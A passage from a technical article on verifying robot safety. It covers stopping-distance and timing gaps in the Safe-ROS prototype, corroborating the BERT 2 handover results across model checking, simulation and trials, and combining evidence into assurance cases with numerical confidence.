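A stop request is useful only if the robot has room to brake. At speed *v*, with a delay *d* and a braking rate *b*, it travels *vd* + *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. The table assumes braking at 1 m/s² and a constant speed during the delay.

| Delay before braking | Highest speed at which 5 cm is enough |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.14 m/s |
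| 0.5 s | 0.09 m/s |

AgileX Robotics gives the Scout Mini's top speed as 10.8 km/h, or 3 m/s. At that speed, with the same braking rate and a 0.1 s delay, the robot would need 4.8 m to stop. The verification of Safe-ROS includes no speed limit, so the claim depends on move_base's settings.

The interceptor adds some of the delay. In the Dafny model, a stop request only changes the variable, and the interceptor sends a zero command only when the next velocity command arrives. If move_base has just crashed, none arrives. The chassis then stops by itself after 500 ms without a command. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s travels 15 cm in that time. The interceptor could avoid this wait by sending a zero command as soon as it receives a stop request.

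The threshold may also refer to the wrong distance. The requirement concerns an obstacle within 5 cm of the robot, but a laser scan contains distances from the sensor. If the scanner is in the middle of the Scout Mini, an obstacle touching the front of the robot is still about 31 cm from the sensor, so the printed code would never react to it. Mounting the scanner at the front would solve the problem there but not at the back. ROS's *sensor_msgs/LaserScan Message* also specifies that programs should discard readings below the scanner's minimum range. If that minimum is above 5 cm, the program should discard every reading that would trigger a stop.

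The robot did stop in the tests, so the deployed scanner position or threshold presumably avoids these problems. Benjumea and colleagues write that the simulated robot stopped before it reached the threshold, but the printed code reacts only to readings below it, so the tests may have used different settings from those in the paper.

### A longer control cycle

Two correct results can still conflict. The motion proof by Mitsch and colleagues holds for any control cycle time, but an engineer has to choose a value to calculate a safe distance. For a robot moving at 1 m/s that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², the safe distance is 0.71 m if the cycle lasts at most 0.1 s. If a timing analysis then shows that the cycle can last 0.3 s, the safe distance rises to 1.19 m.

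If nobody updates the controller, it may accelerate when a drum is 80 cm away, because that is more than 71 cm. By the controller's next decision, 0.3 s later, the robot has travelled 34.5 cm and reached 1.3 m/s. The robot has 45.5 cm left but needs 84.5 cm to stop, so it hits the drum at about 0.88 m/s even though it brakes fully.

Neither the theorem prover nor the timing tool can detect this conflict, because each has only one of the two values. An engineer could easily make this mistake by measuring only the controller's callback and leaving out the sensor and motor delays.

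Such delays can add up at many points in Safe-ROS. Suppose the next scan takes up to 100 ms to arrive, its conversion and transfer to Java take 40 ms, the agent takes 20 ms, the next velocity command comes up to 100 ms later, and the motors respond in 40 ms. No single delay exceeds 100 ms, but together they can reach 300 ms. The engineer should calculate the safe distance from this total and use a runtime monitor to check that the robot responds within that time.

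### Shared parts and competing fallbacks

The two halves of Safe-ROS share a scanner, a computer and some ROS packages. If the scanner stops sending data, move_base can't detect new obstacles and the agent receives no warning when one is close. The plan treats missing information as a sign that the robot is safe. Similarly, if the link between ROS and Java failed, velocity commands could still reach the wheels but stop requests could not. The interceptor could guard against both failures by requiring a regular "all clear" message based on a recent scan, and stopping the robot when the message is late.

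Power is another shared dependency. The chassis has a socket for additional equipment and cuts the power when the battery falls to 20.5 V. If the scanner and computer use this socket, a low battery could disable the navigation software and its safety system together. An engineer would also have to test whether the robot still brakes at the assumed rate without power.

Fallbacks can interfere with each other even when each works as designed. Suppose the robot stops 4 cm from a drum. Reversing might be the safest response, but the interceptor replaces every velocity command with zero, so the robot stays within the threshold and cannot recover by itself. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a stop can leave the robot in a hazardous place.

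The handheld transmitter creates a different conflict. When it is on, its lever determines whether the chassis follows the transmitter or software commands. If an operator selects remote control, the interceptor's zero commands have no effect. This may be the right priority in an emergency, but the claim that the robot stops before hitting an obstacle would need an exception for manual control.

### A checklist for results from different tools

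An engineer can look for such failures by comparing the assumptions behind each result and then testing the places where they meet.

| Item | What to compare | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The signal that makes each shared term true, such as *stopped* | Block the stop request and see whether the agent still believes the robot has stopped |
| Units | The unit, reference point and number format of every shared value | Place an obstacle at a measured distance from each side and read the value in every component |
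| Time | Deadlines, cycle times and data ages, measured from the physical event to the physical response | Measure the time from an obstacle's appearance to braking while the computer is busy |
| Shared hardware and power | Parts that both a function and its backup need | Disconnect the scanner, the communication link and the computer in turn while the robot drives slowly |
| Environment assumptions | Inputs and physical conditions that each tool includes or excludes | Check that every assumed situation can occur in the model, then try low obstacles and slippery floors |
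| Interacting fallbacks | What starts and ends each fallback, and which has priority | Trigger two at once, then remove the cause of each |

The first check should be whether the component results define their terms the same way, because comparing two deadlines is pointless if one ends with a message and the other ends when the wheels stop. Units should also be checked, even when a proof doesn't depend on them. The Scout Mini's chassis expects speeds in millimetres per second, while ROS uses metres per second. This difference doesn't affect the Dafny proof about zero velocity, but a proof about a speed limit of 0.23 m/s would need a model that can represent that value.

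The list comes mostly from one prototype, so other robots will have failures that it misses. It also doesn't replace the conditions for combining contracts, such as the ban on circular dependencies.

### The case for an independent safety layer

Benjumea and colleagues present Safe-ROS as a proof of concept and state its main limits. The AJPF result does not account for perception errors, message delays or inaccurate motors. The method does not derive the safety of the whole robot from its two halves. The operating system and the Docker software that runs the programs are unverified, and the tests did not deliberately introduce faults. In their evaluation, Benjumea and colleagues nevertheless claim that a verified safety function can ensure that critical safety properties are always preserved. That claim is too strong, because a problem in any of these uncovered areas could prevent the robot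 from stopping.

The architecture is still sensible. An agent with one plan and a node with one variable are much easier to verify than move_base, and the repeated stops in simulation show that the navigation software needed a backup. But the backup should have its own sensor, computer and power supply, and a way to brake that the navigation software cannot block. Benjumea and colleagues also want separate computers and redundant sensors in a final version.

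A talk at ROSCon FR (2026), a French ROS conference, takes the stricter position that ROS 2 may request a stop, observe the safety state and adapt the robot's behaviour, but should never implement the safety function itself. That function needs certified equipment with a documented failure rate. The Safe-ROS prototype does not meet this standard because the interceptor, an ordinary ROS node, carries out the stop.

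Safely limited speed, one of the standard functions listed in the talk, would help with the 5 cm threshold. If certified equipment kept the Scout Mini below 0.2 m/s, the robot could stop within 4 cm, assuming the same braking rate and a delay of 0.1 s. The result would no longer depend on move_base's settings.

Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could replace their current agent, but they prefer an agent because they want to add more complex responses, such as returning to a door. This is a good reason to keep the agent, but not to rely on it for the emergency stop. Hardware could stop the robot, and the agent could then decide whether to wait, reverse or leave.

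An independent layer would not make poor navigation acceptable. If the layer fails once in 1,000 uses and the robot needs it ten times per mission, it will fail in about one mission in 100. Engineers should therefore record how often the layer intervenes and treat frequent stops as a fault in the navigation software.

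## Comparing proofs with simulation and physical trials

AJPF and Dafny checked different parts of the stop in Safe-ROS, so neither result could confirm or contradict the other. Corroboration means checking the same requirement by several methods and investigating every disagreement. Webster and colleagues proposed it for robots that work with people, with model checking, simulation and laboratory trials as the methods.

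Model checking, simulation and physical trials each need a model of the system and a version of the requirement, called assets. Model checking uses a formal model and a logical formula. Simulation uses a simulator and runtime monitors called assertion monitors. Trials use the physical robot and the requirement in ordinary language. If the results differ, the cause may be a mistake in one of these assets, a bug in a tool, or a fault in the robot that only some of the methods can reveal. The team corrects what it finds and repeats the checks, ideally until the results agree.

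### The BERT 2 handover

BERT 2 is a humanoid robot with only an upper body. In the study, it hands a table leg to a person who is helping it assemble a table. The robot picks up the leg, holds it out and waits for the person to say they are ready. It then checks whether the person is looking at the leg (gaze), pulling on it (pressure) and touching it (location). It should let go only if all three are true.

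The researchers modelled the handover in PRISM with probabilistic timed automata. The model has nine modules and about 300 lines of code. The modelled person always behaves correctly. The researchers had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each one is right 95% of the time.

The simulation ran the robot's real control code in Gazebo, with simulated sensors and a simplified head and hand for the person. A test generator first used UPPAAL to find a sequence of high-level actions that leads to a chosen situation, such as all three sensors reporting that the person is ready. It then filled in details such as the robot's starting pose and the force of the person's pull. A coverage collector counted how often each monitor performed a check, which helps reveal vacuous results.

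In the laboratory trials, ten volunteers each did ten handovers after practising until they succeeded three times in a row. Eight of the volunteers studied or worked in robotics.

### How the success rates came to agree

The main requirement is that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or at least 60% in a research laboratory. The table lists the results in the order the researchers obtained them.

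| Check | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First PRISM model | 99.9995% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Trials, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Adjusted simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM with sensor error rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| PRISM with each sensor read only once | 90.0% |
| PRISM with grip failures added | 88.2% |
| PRISM with software crashes added | 88.0% |

The first two results differed because the simulated robot dropped the leg in 20% of runs, while the PRISM model did not include drops. The original simulation monitor would have missed them too, because it started only after the sensors had confirmed that the person was ready. The researchers noticed the drops while watching early runs and changed the monitor to start when the robot grasps the leg. They then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it failed three times, which showed that both models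 had been wrong.

Two of the 12 failures in the volunteer trials were grip failures, seven were pressure errors and three were location errors. Recordings showed that the pressure errors occurred when volunteers pulled gently, and the location errors when the motion-tracking system lost track of the leg. The researchers gave the simulator more realistic masses, materials and joint limits. They also made the simulated tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the minimum pull from 5 to 1 newton by trial and error.

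Adding the measured sensor error rates to the PRISM model barely changed its results, because the modelled robot kept reading its three sensors until all were correct or 100 seconds had passed. The rates had been measured per handover, but the model applied them to each reading. The researchers therefore changed the model so that the robot read each sensor only once, then added the kinds of failure the model had left out.

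One of these was a crash in one of the 500 simulated runs, when the control code could not connect to the motion planner in time. A set of 100 trials would miss a fault this rare about 82% of the time. The crash may depend on the load on the computer running the simulation, but the researchers could not rule it out on the real robot.

### Results for the other requirements

For each requirement, the table gives the probability that it is satisfied, as computed by PRISM, and how many of the runs or trials that produced a verdict satisfied it.

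| Requirement | PRISM | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The handover succeeds | 88.0% | 439 of 500 | 88 of 100 |
| 2. If the person is not ready, the robot keeps the object | 100% | 53 of 53 | No verdicts |
| 3. If the person is ready, the robot hands it over | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| 4. The robot decides within a time limit | No figure given | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 5. The robot releases the object, refuses or times out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
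| 6. The hand does not close when the person is too close | Not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| 7. The robot starts at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| 8. Within 10 cm of the person, the hand moves slower than 250 mm/s | Not modelled | No verdicts | 90 of 90 |

The simulation found no violations of requirement 3 because its monitor defined "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready". The monitor therefore could not detect a sensor error. In the trials, the researchers judged readiness by watching the person.

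Requirement 2 has the most serious gap. None of the three methods tested what BERT 2 does when a person isn't ready, although two produced perfect results. In all 500 simulated runs, the person behaved correctly, so the 53 runs that triggered the monitor presumably reflect wrong sensor readings. The person in the PRISM model also behaves correctly, and the final model sets the chance of a false "ready" reading to zero. The researchers chose zero because the physical trials contained no such reading, but every volunteer was ready, so none could have occurred.

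For requirement 7, simulation and trials both showed that the robot sometimes moves too fast when it resets. The paper's text reports 78 violations in the trials, but its table reports 20, which fits the text's description of them as occasional. Nobody had adjusted the simulator to reproduce this fault, so the agreement is better evidence of the simulator's accuracy than the matching success rates are.

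The trial checks for requirements 6 to 8 relied on the robot's own sensors, so a wrong position reading could cause errors in both the robot's behaviour and the check. Webster and colleagues recommend independent sensors for real verification.

The researchers adjusted the models to reach agreement only on requirement 1. They also recommended changes to the robot, including more robust sensing, recovery from software faults and a speed limit during resets, but did not report testing an improved version.

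### Finding the source of a disagreement

Webster and colleagues do not prescribe an order for investigating a disagreement. Their study suggests this one:

1. Compare what each method counts as a success. The different definitions of "ready" explain the conflict over requirement 3.
2. Divide the overall result into separate kinds of failure. Counting the drops explained the whole difference between 100% and 80%.
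3. Measure the disputed quantity on the real robot. The 100 grasps were cheaper than trials with volunteers and showed that both models needed correction.
4. Check what each number refers to, such as one sensor reading or a whole handover.
5. Change one part of a model and repeat the check. When the new sensor error rates left PRISM's result near 100%, the researchers knew to look at how the model used them.
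6. If the models and requirements are right, look for a fault in the robot. Bugs in well-established tools are possible but less likely.

The trial itself may also be wrong. Recording errors cost the BERT 2 study up to seven verdicts on some requirements.

### When agreement is weak evidence

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls agreement between independent methods the "gold standard" for high-risk properties. The final BERT 2 results were not independent. PRISM's answer is the product of four rates:

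(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The model uses the chances of no pressure error, no location error, no grip failure and no crash. The first three come from the trials, so the model had to produce nearly the same success rate as the trials. It would have matched them even if the volunteers had been unusually careful. The researchers also adjusted the simulator to match the trials. Before these adjustments, the two models predicted success rates of 100% and 80%.

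Webster and colleagues summarise the three final figures as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The 0.1% measures only how closely the figures match, and the true success rate is less certain than that. If the trials were independent, 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 93%. This range is below the factory requirement of 95% and above the laboratory requirement of 60%, so the trials alone were enough to reject the first and support the second under these conditions.

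Webster and colleagues concede that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate, but argue that agreement between the methods increases confidence in that rate. They also acknowledge that the close match exaggerates the simulator's accuracy, because the rates of individual failures differ more. For example, location errors occurred in 4.2% of simulated handovers and 3.1% of real ones. They add that rates measured under one set of conditions may not apply under another. The study makes a good case for comparing methods, because the comparison exposed missing failures and a misused error rate, but it is less convincing about the value of the final agreement.

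When results continue to differ, Webster and colleagues suggest using the lowest as a minimum. If three methods estimate reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, all three support a claim of at least 92%. The true reliability could still be lower, because all three estimates could be too high for the same reason.

When two models are based on the same requirement, checks on both can miss an error in it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* bases its RoboChart and PRISM models on one description of a nuclear inspection mission. In an emergency, this robot halts where it is and waits for someone to retrieve it. If the operators wanted it to leave the radiation, as in the Jackal mission, checks on both models could pass even though the behaviour was wrong.

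Farrell and colleagues similarly used one set of FRET requirements for both the Dafny proofs and the runtime monitors of their grasping robot. Physical trials can help catch a bad requirement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that trials of this robot revealed mismatches between the real hardware's limits and requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

Methods can also share assumptions about physics. Mitsch and colleagues note that simulation and formal verification both depend on a model of the hardware and its surroundings. If both models overstate a rover's braking power, their results can agree on a stopping distance that is too short.

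### Fresh trials and separate teams

Once engineers have adjusted a model to match a set of trials, those trials can no longer test its predictions. Trinh and colleagues conclude that model checking accurately predicts their robots' behaviour, but they had refined their model after it failed to predict a collision found in simulation. A fairer test would use new trials, with the predictions written down beforehand.

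New trials are most useful when something about the robot or its task has changed. Suppose engineers let BERT 2 repeat its sensor readings until it runs out of time. A PRISM model that treats each reading as independent would predict a success rate of about 97.8%, limited almost entirely by grip failures and crashes, which would satisfy the factory requirement. But someone who pulls too gently may keep doing so, making every pressure reading wrong. New trials could expose this mistake, whereas the original 100 could not.

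Having separate teams build the simulator and the formal model reduces the risk of copying errors from one to the other. Webster and colleagues warn that model checking and testing the same formal model exposes both methods to the same modelling mistakes. They cite Kirwan et al. (2013), who built a simulator and a formal model of a navigation system independently. Two teams can still misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, so someone who knows how people will use the robot should review both versions, preferably with examples of acceptable and unacceptable runs.

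*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) proposes using proofs about traffic rules to direct simulated drives towards boundary cases. For a rover, these might include a drum just beyond the calculated stopping distance or a floor with barely enough grip. Agreement between proof and trial is more informative in these cases than in an empty room.

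### A swarm and a warehouse robot

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee et al., 2024) applies corroboration to five robots that move items in a cloakroom. The robots must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may enter the surrounding amber zone. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with physical robots, each lasting 200 seconds. An external camera system tracked the physical robots, so errors in their own sensors could not bias the measurements.

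All the methods found that the robots break the fire-exit rule, but the average times differed widely:

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot is in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot is in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot is in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Webster and colleagues chose to compare success rates partly because yes-or-no results can hide such differences. The simulation was good enough to show that the swarm needs a redesign, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how long the exit stays blocked. Abeywickrama and colleagues expected some variation but thought it would be too expensive to run enough physical trials to investigate it.

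The PRISM models provide little independent support because they are built from the simulation data. The model based on the detailed simulation has 46 states with a robot in the red zone, matching the 46 seconds a robot spends there in the simulation.

*Corroborative Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Warehouse Inspection Robot* (2025), a master's dissertation, relies less on copied results. A simulated robot visits six waypoints in order, reads a marker at each and returns to its dock. The PRISM model takes the rate of navigation problems from a published trial of Nav2, not from the simulation. The dissertation compares seven measures and counts a pair of results as agreeing if PRISM's figure lies within the simulation's 95% interval. All seven agree, including these four:

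| Measure | PRISM | Simulation, 276 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the dock | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.3–100% |
| Visits all six waypoints | 96.1% | 93.8% | 90.5–96.2% |
| Returns early because of low battery | 3.5% | 5.8% | 3.5–9.0% |
| Needs at least one navigation recovery | 28.6% | 30.1% | 24.9–35.7% |

This test of agreement is flawed because doing fewer runs widens the interval and makes the test easier to pass. An engineer should instead decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then do enough runs to detect any larger difference.

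The dissertation also shows how PRISM and the simulation can produce similar totals for different reasons. In PRISM, the robot usually fails to return because it cannot recover from a navigation problem. In the simulation, the robot failed to return only once, when a normal docking command and a low-battery command arrived together. The software rejected both, and the robot waited at the last waypoint until its battery was empty. Average energy use was 90.7% of the battery in PRISM and 90.6% in the simulation, but only because PRISM's underestimate for driving between waypoints offset its overestimates for docking and recovery. Both methods calculate energy from the same power equation, and there were no physical trials to check it.

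The agreement on reading markers holds only in good light. With the aisle lights off, the simulated robot detected 68.7% of the markers, and with all the lights off it detected none. The PRISM model still used the 99.988% detection rate that its author had taken from published tests.

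## Combining the results into one assurance claim

Agreement between methods makes an individual result more credible, but whoever approves a robot has to judge a claim about the whole system. An assurance case connects that claim to the separate results and records the assumptions behind each one.

### Drafting the argument

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Yan and colleagues explain its six main elements. A goal is a claim about the system. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is the evidence for a goal. Context fixes the meaning of terms, an assumption is something the argument relies on without proof, and a justification explains why a step is acceptable.

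Consider an invented inspection rover similar to the Jackal. The main goal is that the rover does not hit a drum during a mission. The context defines a mission as ten drives between waypoints in one particular store, where the floor is level and the drums don't move. The strategy is to prove that no collision can happen if certain assumptions hold, and then to show how rarely they fail. Five smaller goals carry this out:

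| Smaller goal | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The controller always leaves enough room to stop | Motion proof, with a monitor on the real controller | Correct distances, a control cycle of at most 0.1 s, and braking at 1 m/s² or more |
| The control cycle lasts at most 0.1 s | Response-time analysis | No callback runs longer than the time used in the analysis |
| The detector reports every drum in time and never overstates its distance | Test drives in lit aisles | The aisle is lit |
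| The agent never starts a drive in an aisle that it believes is dark | Model checking with AJPF | The light sensor is right |
| The brakes reach 1 m/s² | Braking tests in the store | The floor stays as it was in the tests |

The claim includes the agent's goal because the detector tests cover only lit aisles. If the test drives include the light sensor, a wrong light reading that sends the rover into a dark aisle counts as a detector failure. The engineer then has to measure failures of the three remaining assumptions: the detector is correct, the callbacks keep to their times, and the brakes are strong enough.

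### Adding up the failure rates

The proof rules out a collision while all three assumptions hold, so a collision requires at least one of them to fail. Therefore:

P(collision) ≤ P(detector fails) + P(timing fails) + P(brakes fail)

Suppose tests show that these failures occur in at most 1%, 0.5% and 0.2% of missions. The chance of a collision is then at most the sum of these limits, 1.7% per mission, even if the failures are not independent. A weak battery might slow the computer and the brakes together, but the sum counts missions with two failures twice, so it can only be too high. Assuming independence would lower the limit only to 1.69%.

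All the rates must refer to the same unit. If a detector fails on at most 1 approach in 1,000, adding that rate over ten approaches gives a failure in at most 1% of ten-approach missions.

Each rate is an upper bound estimated from tests, and the bound may be wrong. If each bound has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, so the engineer can have only 85% confidence in the total of 1.7%. To reach 95% confidence in the total, each bound needs about 98.3%. The table shows how many tests this requires, using the earlier formula for failure-free tests, where each trial is a test as demanding as a whole mission.

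| Assumption | Failure rate to show | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 98.3% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1% | about 300 | about 410 |
| Callback times | 0.5% | about 600 | about 820 |
| Brakes | 0.2% | about 1,500 | about 2,050 |

The engineer can also divide the 5% of doubt unequally. If detector trials are expensive and the others are cheap, allowing 4% for the detector and 0.5% for each of the others reduces the number of detector trials needed to about 320.

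Checking all three assumptions during the same missions requires fewer tests overall. If none of them fails in 175 missions, the engineer has 95% confidence that the chance of any failing in a mission is at most 1.7%. But a separate braking test takes seconds, and the engineer may not have to repeat the braking tests after replacing the detector.

### Why a proof is not probability 1

The sum has no term for the proof itself. Leaving it out would be justified only if the theorem certainly held for this rover, but the model might differ from the program, the theorem prover might have a bug, or the specification might be wrong. The list of assumptions might also be incomplete, for example because the scanner can't detect a drum lying on its side.

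Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculate how much doubt a proof can leave. A multi-legged argument supports one claim with several lines of evidence. Theirs uses a successful formal verification and 4,602 tests without a failure to support the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The specification used in the verification may be wrong, and they pessimistically assume that the verification would still succeed if it were. The test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test passed, may also be wrong.

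In one example with illustrative probabilities, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and they tend to be right or wrong together. The proof alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the tests alone leave 7.4%. Multiplying these doubts as if they were independent would give a combined doubt of 0.9%. The model gives 6.2%, because one misunderstanding can make both the specification and the oracle wrong.

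Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example combines two doubts of 12% into one of 4.5%. Its printed probabilities make the specification and oracle negatively associated, although they describe the association as positive. The oracle has a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, and 38% if the specification is right. This is hard to believe, since people usually derive the oracle from the specification. If the association is reversed and everything else stays the same, their formula leaves about 9% doubt, so the second line of evidence helps much less.

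Good test results can lower confidence in a claim. Littlewood and Wright used a computer search to find beliefs under which 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. Confidence falls because a broken oracle would also explain the lack of failures, and the probability that the oracle is broken rises from 0.6% to 47%. They take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. An engineer can check for a broken oracle by deliberately causing failures, such as driving the rover into a foam drum, and confirming that the test software reports them.

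### Counting methods

Cardoso and colleagues grade confidence by counting the kinds of verification method used, much like Farrell and colleagues' score for a planetary rover. For a small inspection rover, Cardoso and colleagues count seven of nine possible combinations of method and component, because only testing suits the detector. They leave systems with loops to future work.

Such a count can draw attention to a component with little evidence, but it doesn't measure the risk of a collision. In the invented rover, checking the agent with two more methods would raise the count but not change the 1.7% figure. Another thousand detector trials without a failure would lower that figure, but those trials wouldn't add to the count.

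The value of a second verification method depends on how its evidence relates to that of the first. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, in which each piece of evidence supports the whole claim, from complementary ones, in which each piece supports part of it. Tests and a proof of the same property are alternatives. Evidence about the rover's detector is complementary to evidence about its brakes, and more evidence about one component can't make up for a failure of the other.

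Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much this matters. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging assurance cases. In their example, three smaller claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relation between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, with any dependence among them | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
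| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate share of the possible problems | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

All three of the rover's test bounds must be right, so the sum of doubts applies. Each bound has 95% confidence, which leaves 5% doubt, so the total doubt is 15% and the combined confidence is 85%. An engineer who used the last row by mistake would get 99.99%.

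Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, because it gives a very low result for any large argument, almost regardless of how the argument works. They suggest a weighted average when the smaller claims concern separate hazards or components. But an average is too high if every component has to work. If confidence in each of ten components is 95%, the average is also 95%, while the sum of doubts guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten claims are true.

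### Starting from a prior belief

The trial numbers for the rover do not reflect anything the engineer already believes about the software. Bayesian inference expresses such beliefs as a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that assessors can seldom justify a complete prior distribution, and that the choice of prior strongly affects the result when tests produce few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief and uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits it.

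For example, suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the rover's stopping software has no dangerous fault, and wants to show that it fails in at most 1% of missions. The least favourable distribution puts the other 10% on a failure rate just above 1%, because unacceptable software of this kind is the most likely to pass the tests. After *n* missions without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least:

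0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>)

This reaches 95% after 75 missions, compared with about 300 without the prior belief.

The content of the belief matters as much as its strength. If the engineer is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1%, and believes nothing more specific, the least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1% and 10% on a rate just above it. Software with either rate passes the tests almost equally often, so no number of successful missions raises the confidence in that bound above 90%.

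A proof is useful here because it gives reason to believe that a program has no dangerous faults at all. That belief is plausible for a small agent or monitor, but nobody could justify it for a learned detector.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an extension for introducing vehicles in stages. Operators limit the risk at first, and each period of safe operation raises the guaranteed chance that the next will be free of failures. The rover could similarly start with empty drums.

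### For and against a number

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper risk assessment needs a numerical measure of confidence. A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby cite supports them:

*R* = *P* × *R*<sub>ok</sub> + (1 − *P*) × *R*<sub>not ok</sub>

Here *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*<sub>ok</sub> is the risk if it is correct and *R*<sub>not ok</sub> is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the engineer is 95% confident in the rover's argument and pessimistically assumes that a collision is certain if it is wrong. The risk is then 6.6% per mission instead of 1.7%. Halving the 1.7% through more testing would reduce the total only to 5.8%, whereas raising confidence in the argument to 99% would reduce it to 2.7%. Without a number for confidence, the engineer might do more testing when strengthening the argument would reduce the risk further.

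The main objection is that a precise number can conceal guesswork. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. The calculations can also be insensitive to obvious problems. When critics of an earlier method lowered its confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

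Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, judge a case by its logical soundness, its probabilities, its response to defeaters and its remaining risks. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may be false. One for the rover is that the lights could go out halfway through a drive, since the agent checks them only at the start. Assessors leave the numerical calculation until last. If an important claim is unsound, they have to repair the argument first, so a strong average can't hide the flaw.

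This order addresses the critics' extreme example but doesn't show that the remaining numbers are accurate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried the method and left open whether its probabilities are worth the effort. Researchers continue to propose other methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which can represent missing evidence as uncertainty instead of forcing a single probability.

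For the rover, the numbers for the three measured assumptions are well founded, but any number for whether the list of assumptions is complete is much less so. An engineer should report the two separately, because a combined figure would present a guess as if it had been measured.

### What practitioners do

Professionals who write assurance cases rarely calculate confidence in them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 of these professionals, who averaged 16 years' experience in assurance.

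| Method or opinion | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Use review by colleagues or independent experts | 19 |
| Use defeaters | 12 |
| Use checklists | 9 |
| Have used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| Have a negative opinion of numerical methods | 13 |

Several people doubted that the numerical methods work, and some thought an unfounded number was worse than no number at all. The workload is another obstacle, because one method needs four inputs for every piece of evidence and three more for every claim above it, and an industrial argument can have about 500 elements.

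Defeaters had clearer benefits. One practitioner's organisation found about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, and roughly half were hard to fix. But the practitioners had no rule for when to stop looking. One participant also thought that people relied too much on reviews.

Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional contacts, and only two of them had worked on assurance cases for robotics and automation. The study therefore can't show how common these practices are among robot builders. Most of the critics of numerical methods had never used one on a real system, so their opinions are better evidence that they distrust the methods than that the methods give poor results.

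### Keeping the argument up to date

An assurance case can become wrong when the robot changes, for example if a software update lengthens the control cycle. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* presents PRISM2GSN, a tool that partly automates updating the assurance case for a nuclear inspection robot.

When an engineer saves a file of PRISM properties, the tool runs the model checker and writes a new GSN argument. The argument has one main goal, a strategy, and a smaller goal for each property, with that property's result as evidence. Editing only the robot's model doesn't start an update, because the property file is the trigger. Engineers still have to link RoboChart results by hand.

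Automatic updating doesn't check whether a formula matches its description. One property's description is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter Caution mode. The formula is:

`P>=1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)]`

The formula requires that the robot is certain, at some moment, to be in Caution mode while the radiation is at warning level. In the printed model, a mission has at most four moves, each with about an 8% chance of a warning-level reading, so more than 70% of missions have no such reading and the formula is false. The formula can also be true when the robot behaves wrongly, since a robot that ignored one warning and obeyed the next would satisfy it. The printed model allows a warning to go unanswered, because the robot can move on and take a new reading before the safety module reacts.

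The researchers also plan monitors that would reopen a goal if an assumption failed during operation or if confidence fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Each goal would carry an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence, so engineers could decide what to recheck first. The researchers have not yet built these parts. For the invented rover, a simpler first step would be to store the control cycle time once and use that value in both the timing analysis and the motion proof.

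### What regulators and standards require

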